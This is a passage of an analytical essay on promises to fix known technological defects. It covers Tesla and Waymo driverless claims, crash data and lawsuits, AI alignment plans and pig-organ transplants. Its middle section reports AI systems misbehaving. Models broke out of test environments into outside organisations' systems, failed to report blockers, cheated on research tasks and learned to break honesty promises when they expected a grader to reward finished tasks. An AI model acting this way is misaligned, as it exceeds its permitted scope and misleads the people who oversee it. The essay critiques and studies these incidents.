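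Tesla next called the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". This name was more accurate because it indicated that the driver must supervise, but it kept the original promise as the main term, put the present limitation in brackets, and implied that an unsupervised version would follow. Tesla's European name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", shows that the company could describe its driver assistance without a forecast.

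Some early Tesla buyers may never get what they paid for. According to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that HW3, the computer in roughly four million Teslas, has a hardware bug that cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's. If HW3 can't run the finished software, no update will fix those cars, although Tesla could replace the computer.

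### Waymo's limited areas

Waymo's early forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2018 Waymo planned to have up to 20,000 Jaguars built for its service in about two years, but in 2020 its whole fleet still numbered in the hundreds.

Waymo's public driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix, the cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. After the first million miles across its service areas, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. By October 2026, the company operated in 15 major American cities and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

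Waymo made the problem smaller by limiting where its cars drove. Engineers can prepare for one city's streets, and they don't have to design for snow if the cars never drive in it. Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras. When a Waymo car encounters a situation its software has trouble interpreting, it can request information from a human in a remote office. These measures do not remove the defect everywhere, and people outside the service areas get no benefit.

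### How often Waymo's cars crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles. On its safety page, Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. Teoh and colleagues independently checked the earlier record, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and have submitted their study to a journal.

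| Type of crash | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Any crash people would probably report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

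The two human injury rates, 3.77 and 1.49, differ because nobody knows exactly how often people crash. Federal researchers estimate that drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to account for these. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes.

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' reports on 736 crashes of automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded 78 per cent of the crashes as too minor. This judgement is subjective, and their figures for human drivers cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars drove in only part of each.

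A deliberately harsh comparison sets Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which includes alleged and minor injuries, against the lower human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of its advantage.

Both human baselines include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the comparisons show only that Waymo does better than the average driver, not that it does better than a careful one. Neither baseline adjusts for the time of day. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The researchers accept that this biases the comparison but note that having fewer people at risk can also be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic.

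The data are weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so an average driver could easily have covered Waymo's 50 million miles without one. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically reliable comparison of fatal crashes.

Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor.

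Tesla has published too little data for a similar comparison. In December 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. In January, the news site Electrek had estimated one crash per 55,000 miles, or about 18 per million. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars had about 7 reported crashes per million miles, including minor ones. This comparison is only rough, because the Tesla estimate rests on a small, new fleet and the reporting rules have changed.

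### Recalls and the California case

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can press a manufacturer to recall unsafe cars. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the Full Self-Driving beta could go straight from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without fully stopping. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Both times Tesla sent the cars a software update. Musk called the word "recall" anachronistic for such updates, and to owners they do look much like routine improvements. But after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the December update had worked.

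The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" broke state law, because the cars could not drive autonomously when Tesla advertised them and still could not. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently dropped the proposed manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) reports that the company dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time to avoid any suspension.

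The DMV had judged Tesla's words by what its cars could do at the time, so it did not need to decide whether Musk's forecasts might come true. But almost five years passed between the advertisements and the correction, and Tesla did not lose any licence.

Customers who bought the option have had less success. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers then asked the full court to reconsider and to clarify the standard for such cases, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. If the ruling stands, buyers may have to sue individually, which could cost more than the option did. Shareholders who sued over the forecasts also failed in 2024, when a judge treated Musk's statements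 as vague corporate optimism.

### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

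Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that its name encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury considered the design, the warnings and the marketing, so the verdict does not show how much the name contributed.

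The sum is still in dispute. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla calculates the limit from its own $43 million share, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs calculate it from the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the award unchanged.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to add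 features that are not standard in the industry.

### Tesla in late 2026

Tesla now runs robotaxis without a supervisor in the car. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with supervisors on board, and some cars there started running without them in January 2026. By December, unsupervised cars were operating in eight urban areas, though most service areas covered only a small part of the city. Texas had 1,958 Tesla robotaxis on its register, compared with the million or more that Musk had forecast for 2020. In the Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. NHTSA was checking whether the Cybercab met federal safety standards and investigating reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools.

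Tesla has moved closer to Waymo's method with its robotaxis, opening one area at a time and at first keeping an employee in the car. It has not yet carried out its plan to turn customers' cars into robotaxis. In July 2025 Musk said owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026, but in October 2026 Tesla postponed this to 2027.

Tesla has also continued to sell products before customers can use them. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that Cybercab buyers would not yet be able to use the car. Tesla opened sales to "select customers" in November, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

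### Applying the four checks

Musk's forecasts are unusually specific about dates and targets. Anyone can check whether there were a million robotaxis in 2020, or whether a car drove across America without anyone touching the controls. This is why his record looks so poor beside those of people who only promised improvement. Waymo's safety page gives no date for when its cars will be able to drive everywhere, but it reports results with enough data for outsiders to recalculate them.

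Tesla and Waymo each had a plausible explanation of how their cars would become good enough. Musk expected cameras and neural networks to improve until they matched human drivers, but outsiders could not tell how close they were. Waymo's explanation was easier to check because the company opened service in each area only when it judged its cars ready, and outsiders could then use its crash reports to check that judgment.

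Listeners had reason to doubt Tesla by about 2018, when its deadlines for full autonomy and the cross-country drive had passed. Waymo's forecasting record is mixed. Its safety record is much better, but both studies warn against assuming that it will hold in new conditions.

Tesla's customers paid early and had to supervise the system, and a Florida jury held one driver mostly responsible for a crash that happened when he failed to do so. The people he hit had not agreed to the risk. Waymo's passengers do not have to take over when the software fails, but its cars also put strangers at risk. In 2026, federal investigators examined a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

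### Whether a late promise does harm

Musk's defenders can argue that missed deadlines do little harm if the technology eventually arrives. Ambitious deadlines may attract money and engineers, and Tesla's robotaxis exist. Technologies such as machine translation also arrived decades after their first deadlines.

Someone who bought Tesla's self-driving option in 2016 expected their own car to drive itself. Ten years later, Tesla runs robotaxis in parts of eight urban areas, including Austin, but that service does not give the buyer what they paid for, and they may have already sold or scrapped the car.

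Drivers may also pay less attention if they believe that their car can almost drive itself. The 2023 recall shows that inattention was a problem, and the Florida crash shows that it can kill. Neither proves that Musk's forecasts caused the inattention, since drivers also relax when a system works well most of the time. But if a forecast leads even a few drivers to stop watching the road, it does harm that meeting the deadline later does not undo.

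### The argument that delay costs lives

Carmakers have a serious reply to calls for caution. Human drivers kill and injure people every day, and imperfect automation could save lives that would be lost while waiting for perfect automation. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Tesla likewise warned that the Florida verdict would set back life-saving technology.

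The argument is strong for Waymo. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes involving serious injury or death than its cars did over the same 271.3 million miles. Extra traffic would be unlikely to cancel this benefit, because at the injury rates Waymo reports, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

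But RAND's comparison assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer than people, and a company has to show this before it can use the argument. Waymo gathered the evidence by operating in limited areas, which exposed relatively few people to risk. Tesla has published no comparable evidence for its robotaxis. A supervised system needs a different test: whether the driver and the software together crash less than the same driver would in a similar car without the software.

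Releasing a car too early can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

The argument is also about when to release a car and does not extend to what to call it. California let Tesla keep selling the same driver assistance under a more accurate name, so correcting the name did not delay any safety benefit.

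## Misaligned behaviour in advanced models

Misalignment is behaviour of an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intend. Examples include a chatbot that flatters people and an agent that cheats on a task or enters a computer without permission. The leading AI companies hope that more capable AI will do much of the work of removing this defect. AI systems would then help repair systems of their own kind, whereas a driverless car takes no part in the engineers' work to improve it.

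### OpenAI's plan of 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people, which it thought could arrive within the decade. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), written by the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, admitted that the company had no way to steer such a system. Developers relied on people to judge a model's behaviour during training. Leike and Sutskever expected this method to fail because people could not reliably judge the work of models much smarter than themselves.

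OpenAI proposed to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work and align stronger systems step by step. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes the plan as building a "trustworthy" researcher of this kind and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

The plan included three ways to make the researcher trustworthy. AI systems would help people evaluate answers that were too hard to judge unaided, an approach called scalable oversight. As part of this work, the team would also study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Programs would search the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether its methods caught them.

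This promise was unusually specific. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. It named a mechanism and a rough criterion of success, which was evidence that would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. Leike and Sutskever also said that success was not guaranteed. Nobody had a record of keeping similar promises, because nobody had built such a system. The harm of failure could fall on everyone, since the announcement mentioned human extinction.

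OpenAI also promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured after July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the commitment would equal 2 per cent of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the team was formed, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received the promised share. Van Lente's protected space usually lasts while a technology fails to perform, but this one closed three years before the deadline.

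OpenAI formed a "mission alignment" team later that year, apparently in September. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company had broken up this team too, naming its leader "chief futurist" and giving its other members new roles.

### The same idea in 2026

The idea of an automated alignment researcher outlived both teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would set its own research questions. OpenAI says the system could also work on safety and alignment.

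In 2023, OpenAI planned to solve the alignment problem by July 2027. It now does not expect to have the automated researcher that would help solve it until eight months after that date. It no longer gives a date for a solution, and says it cannot assume that alignment will progress as fast as capability.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was even franker on the same day. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the company's most urgent task is to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. But he believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. This position is more credible to outsiders than the 2023 plan, but unlike that plan, it sets no deadline for alignment itself that they could check.

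Outsiders can check whether OpenAI met its deadline for the intern only with OpenAI's help. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded. One of OpenAI's main figures is that its research organisation uses 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, which measures effort rather than results. OpenAI also reports success rates, which show how much help the agents still need. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

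Anthropic is more tentative about the idea, saying that once its model Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want" it to align its stronger successors directly. In May 2026 the company's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, according to Lermen (2026). The same paper cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research, the proposed remedy, as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

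### The case for automated alignment research

The argument for the plan is mainly about labour. As models become more capable, developers have more behaviour to check, and they can't train human specialists nearly as fast. But more capable models can also do more research, and developers could direct some of it at safety. Pachocki adds that advances in alignment have generally come alongside advances in AI. He also thinks people are unlikely to work out soon how models generalise from their training, at least without more powerful AI to help.

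Anthropic has published some of the best evidence for this argument. It asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude searched the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic measured how far each method closed the "safety gap", the distance between a model's original score and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 40 to 91 out of 100 would close 85 per cent of the gap.

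Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For deception, it closed 85 per cent on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by a smaller margin of 20 per cent. The 28 human researchers across the whole study had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. Anthropic accepts that this was not a direct comparison. It does show that an agent can keep trying, which is one advantage of automated labour.

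Another of Anthropic's tests came closer to the 2023 plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, and its best method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, describes the limits of these results. Public tests or automated tools could measure all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

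Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the automated researchers' work, or 2.4 per cent. It used another Claude model to search for these attempts and is "cautiously optimistic" that this model caught most of the cheating, but warns that the same may not be true of future models.

### When the helper shares the defect

A misaligned AI helper might sabotage alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set this possibility aside and argue that the plan to automate the research could fail even if the helpers have no hidden aims. The four researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

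They describe a plan in which one generation of AI agents, working with people, gathers evidence on whether the next generation is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the company uses the new generation to assess the one after that. Each assessment has to be right, because an overconfident one could put a misaligned system in charge of the next.

Parts of this work are easy to check, such as whether a piece of code runs, but others require judgements that people often get wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers test it in artificial situations and must then judge how far the results apply to real ones. They must also judge how far different tests support one another. Three tests that each miss a dangerous model one time in ten will all miss it only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may all miss it one time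 in ten if they rest on the same mistaken assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make such errors too, but they expect automated research to make the errors harder to find. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. Some will be mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share the same training, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. Other sciences correct their errors through repeated experiments, but here the experiment that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous system.

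Anthropic's results do not answer this objection, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. In a post on the experiment, Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues and explains that it chose misbehaviour with existing tests partly because it could then judge methods by an objective score instead of relying on a fallible person. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the alignment problem researchers can reduce to such scores. Automated labour should help a great deal if they can reduce most of the problem this way, but if the hardest part is deciding what the scores mean, more labour will produce more results that people misjudge.

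Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at tasks that people are bad at judging: scalable oversight, and training agents on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over. OpenAI named both in July 2023. Almost three years later, Bowkis and colleagues still described them as open research problems and found minimal progress.

### Whether newer models misbehave less

The promise also assumes that development reduces misalignment, or at least that each generation of models is sound enough to help with the next. Measurements from 2026 support this assumption for some kinds of misbehaviour and contradict it for others.

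The clearest improvement followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that, without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. It also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions in simulated office and browsing tasks. But OpenAI wrote the scope test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. A company's own figures can be much better than those outsiders measure, as IBM's were for its face analysis program. Outsiders may also not hear of every failure. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, in which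 its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

The next models were less of an advance. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". A user who isn't told about the missing file may rely on work the model never did.

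OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions help Codex users but do not change the model itself. Google Photos took a similar approach when it stopped showing a label that it could not reliably apply.

An experiment on an older model suggests that training can also make a kind of misalignment worse. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

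*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents that said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor.

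Early in training, the model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. An ordinary test of honesty could therefore have shown an improvement while the model's behaviour was coming to depend more on what it expected to score well. This makes a good result such as Astra's harder to interpret, although the study does not show that Astra has the same fault.

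The versions of o3 in the experiment had not gone through safety training, unlike the models that companies sell, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training is enough to remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same score as one that shares the developers' aims. They expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

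### Anthropic's two explanations

During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left them connected.

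Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company thought they believed it. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It found that the models had explained away considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, which it called biased reasoning. They had also pursued their tasks even when doing so could cause harm, which it called recklessness. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

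In earlier cases, companies seldom replaced an excuse with a less flattering one. A wrong setting is quick to fix, but Anthropic was now describing a fault in the product it sells. The correction also matters for automated research, because people who supervise an AI researcher will often have to decide how much to trust its account of its own work.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a likely contributor. Models learn by practising on many training tasks, some of which reward cheating or cannot be completed without it. By spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty. To test the explanation, it later trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that invite cheating. In simulations,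 this model misbehaved more severely than any of the company's public models.

This is a named mechanism that others can examine, and it suggests a fairly direct way to improve. It also counts against the idea that progress will fix the defect, since the faulty tasks got through because of pressure to produce more training.

When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which the company still considers concerning. Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours and tightened its rules for outside partners. It has promised to expand its alignment training and to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour. METR, an independent evaluation group, is to investigate the incidents. Anthropic has set no target or deadline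 for lowering the 30 per cent rate. Instead, it argues that the industry should adopt a way to coordinate its pace so that safety research has time to keep up.

### Danger as proof of power

Some critics think companies gain from talking about such dangers. In their view, warning that a product could threaten humanity advertises it as very powerful, and also supports its builders' claim to authority, because they appear to understand the threat best.

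Andreu Belsunces develops this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* by distinguishing "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. Deep hype promises changes to civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can show now that the promise has failed. Belsunces finds that fear sustains it alongside hope, because talk of extinction lets technology leaders appear as ethical guardians of the future and draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems and lost jobs.

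Barkett finds a subtler version in the essays by Altman and Amodei. Both men describe a future that depends on the technology their companies build, without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors. A reader can conclude that the companies are indispensable even though neither man says so. Barkett calls this "implicit indispensability".

Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean exaggerated public alarm about a group or activity, usually stirred up by outsiders such as politicians and newspapers. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that with AI, the people who raise the alarm also sell the product, and that saying a technology could destroy civilisation serves as proof of its power and market value. They also object to talk of "rogue" agents in the Hugging Face incident, which in their view presented a failure of corporate security as a quirk of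 the machine.

The Superalignment announcement fits their description fairly well. It named human extinction as a risk, then invited engineers to join OpenAI. But none of the three papers measures how such warnings affect an audience, and the objection to "rogue" agents only partly fits Anthropic's case. Calling the behaviour misaligned does shift attention to the machine, but Anthropic also blamed its own security and training practices.

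The companies did not invent the warnings either. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger, in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding. Belsunces wrongly places the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development after Altman's testimony to the US Senate. The letter appeared in March 2023, almost eight weeks before the hearing, so it cannot have been a response to the testimony. Belsunces does note that Elon Musk, who had his own interests in AI, had funded the institute generously.

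Many of the people now warning about AI have nothing to sell. Bowkis and colleagues work for a government. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

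A resignation is good evidence that someone means what they say, though it does not make them right. It also shows that someone can accept one part of the supposed advertisement and reject the other. Coxon accepted that the technology was dangerous and concluded that the companies should not be trusted with it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, drew a similar conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

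Warnings from a company's leaders can be sincere and still help the company, but they can also hurt it. Anthropic included the risk to humanity in its share prospectus, which may put investors off. Nonprofits have cited company leaders' warnings in a lawsuit that seeks to stop development of the most advanced models.

What a company gives up is a better guide to how seriously it takes its own warning than the warning's timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day as the company's figures on faster research. But that summer OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its use of computing power for such training fell sharply. OpenAI gave up much less under a later restriction. In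 the week after it tightened security around Astra on 7 August, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but its researchers used the free machines for other work, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop.

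## Earlier technologies: animal organs, low-tar cigarettes, carbon capture and airliners

Most promises about AI are too recent to judge, but some older technologies have longer records. Surgeons hoped to replace failing human organs with pigs' organs, tobacco companies sold cigarettes that seemed less harmful, governments counted on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations, and airlines flew jets that crashed far more often than today's. In each case people knew about a serious defect and expected it to be fixed. These cases show what the fix depended on and who suffered in the meantime, but four cases picked for their contrasts cannot show how often such promises come true.

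### Pig organs for people

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or cells into people, could relieve the shortage of human donors, but it has two known defects. The human immune system attacks pig organs, sometimes within minutes, because of the differences between the species. Pigs are also similar enough to people that a pig virus could infect the patient and perhaps spread to others.

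In the early 1990s, biologists were adding human genes to pigs so that a transplant patient's immune system would treat the pigs' tissue as human. This was a specific mechanism for preventing hyperacute rejection, the fastest immune attack. A leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996 but never did. About ten years after the first excitement, Brown and Michael asked people who had been close to the field what had gone wrong.

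Their explanations differed. One researcher pointed to the huge market for pharmaceutical companies, since every recipient of a pig organ would need drugs to suppress the immune system. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist who had expected the added genes to solve the whole problem, and a drug company that had believed this. A commercial researcher said people had thought a pig organ would behave like a human one once they overcame hyperacute rejection, but they then found other immune barriers.

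A government regulator remembered thinking that once hyperacute rejection was solved, "it would all be plain sailing". The committee that oversaw the field included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone expected the technology to provide whole organs. The possible use of animal cells to treat brain diseases got less attention.

The biological explanation is the most useful for judging other promises to fix known defects. A fix can overcome the barrier it was designed for and still leave the patient without a usable organ, and researchers may not discover the next barrier until they are past the first. Assuming that the first success means the rest will follow is an example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.

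*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes how the failed forecasts harmed patients and laboratory animals. Brown and Michael held discussion groups with patients who might have benefited from implanted animal cells, including people with Parkinson's disease. One man said that people kept telling him about the latest breakthrough, which then "sort of gets lost". Another participant wanted scientists to keep such news in the medical journals until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from general use. The experiments on primates were among the most severe that British law allowed, and regulators permitted them because of the expected benefit to patients. One member of the oversight committee thought that people had grossly overestimated that benefit.

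The drug company Novartis suddenly withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British firm doing much of the work, just as leaked reports described the concealment of negative findings. Brown sees this as an example of a pattern van Lente had noticed, in which growing doubts about a technology force its promoters to promise more to keep their supporters, until they can no longer do so and expectations collapse.

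A biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that the first phase of xenotransplantation was ending and that nobody knew whether there would be a second. He thought the field would need new people and more robust technology to return. A second phase did follow, and researchers can now edit many of a pig's genes. Fierce Biotech's *Revivicor sees 2 months of normal function from a xenotransplanted kidney-plus-thymus* describes pigs in which Revivicor disabled four pig genes and added six from human DNA. The changes help the organ get past the immune system and stop it from growing too large for a person.

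The first patients to receive organs from gene-edited pigs did not live long. Two people received hearts in 2022 and 2023 and survived for six to eight weeks, according to Social Science Space's *The Mystery of Xenotransplantation for Social Sciences* (2025). The first living recipient of a pig kidney died in 2024, 52 days after the transplant, of heart problems that the hospital considered unrelated to it. By September 2025, no earlier gene-edited pig organ had lasted longer than 130 days, Fortune (2025) reported.

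Tim Andrews of New Hampshire received a pig kidney in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for a record 271 days, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. His doctors successfully treated an early episode of rejection. After about six months he had an infection, so they reduced his immunosuppressive drugs, and the kidney's small blood vessels then became damaged and inflamed. Surgeons removed the kidney in October. Andrews spent 82 days back on dialysis, according to The Jerusalem Post, before he received a human kidney in January 2026.

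Andrews's doctors detected no pig infection, which is encouraging but is only one case. Doctors had found a pig virus in the man who received the first pig heart. The hospital team now presents the pig kidney mainly as a way to keep a patient off dialysis until a human organ arrives. Andrews's case supports this use, which is more modest than the promise of the 1990s.

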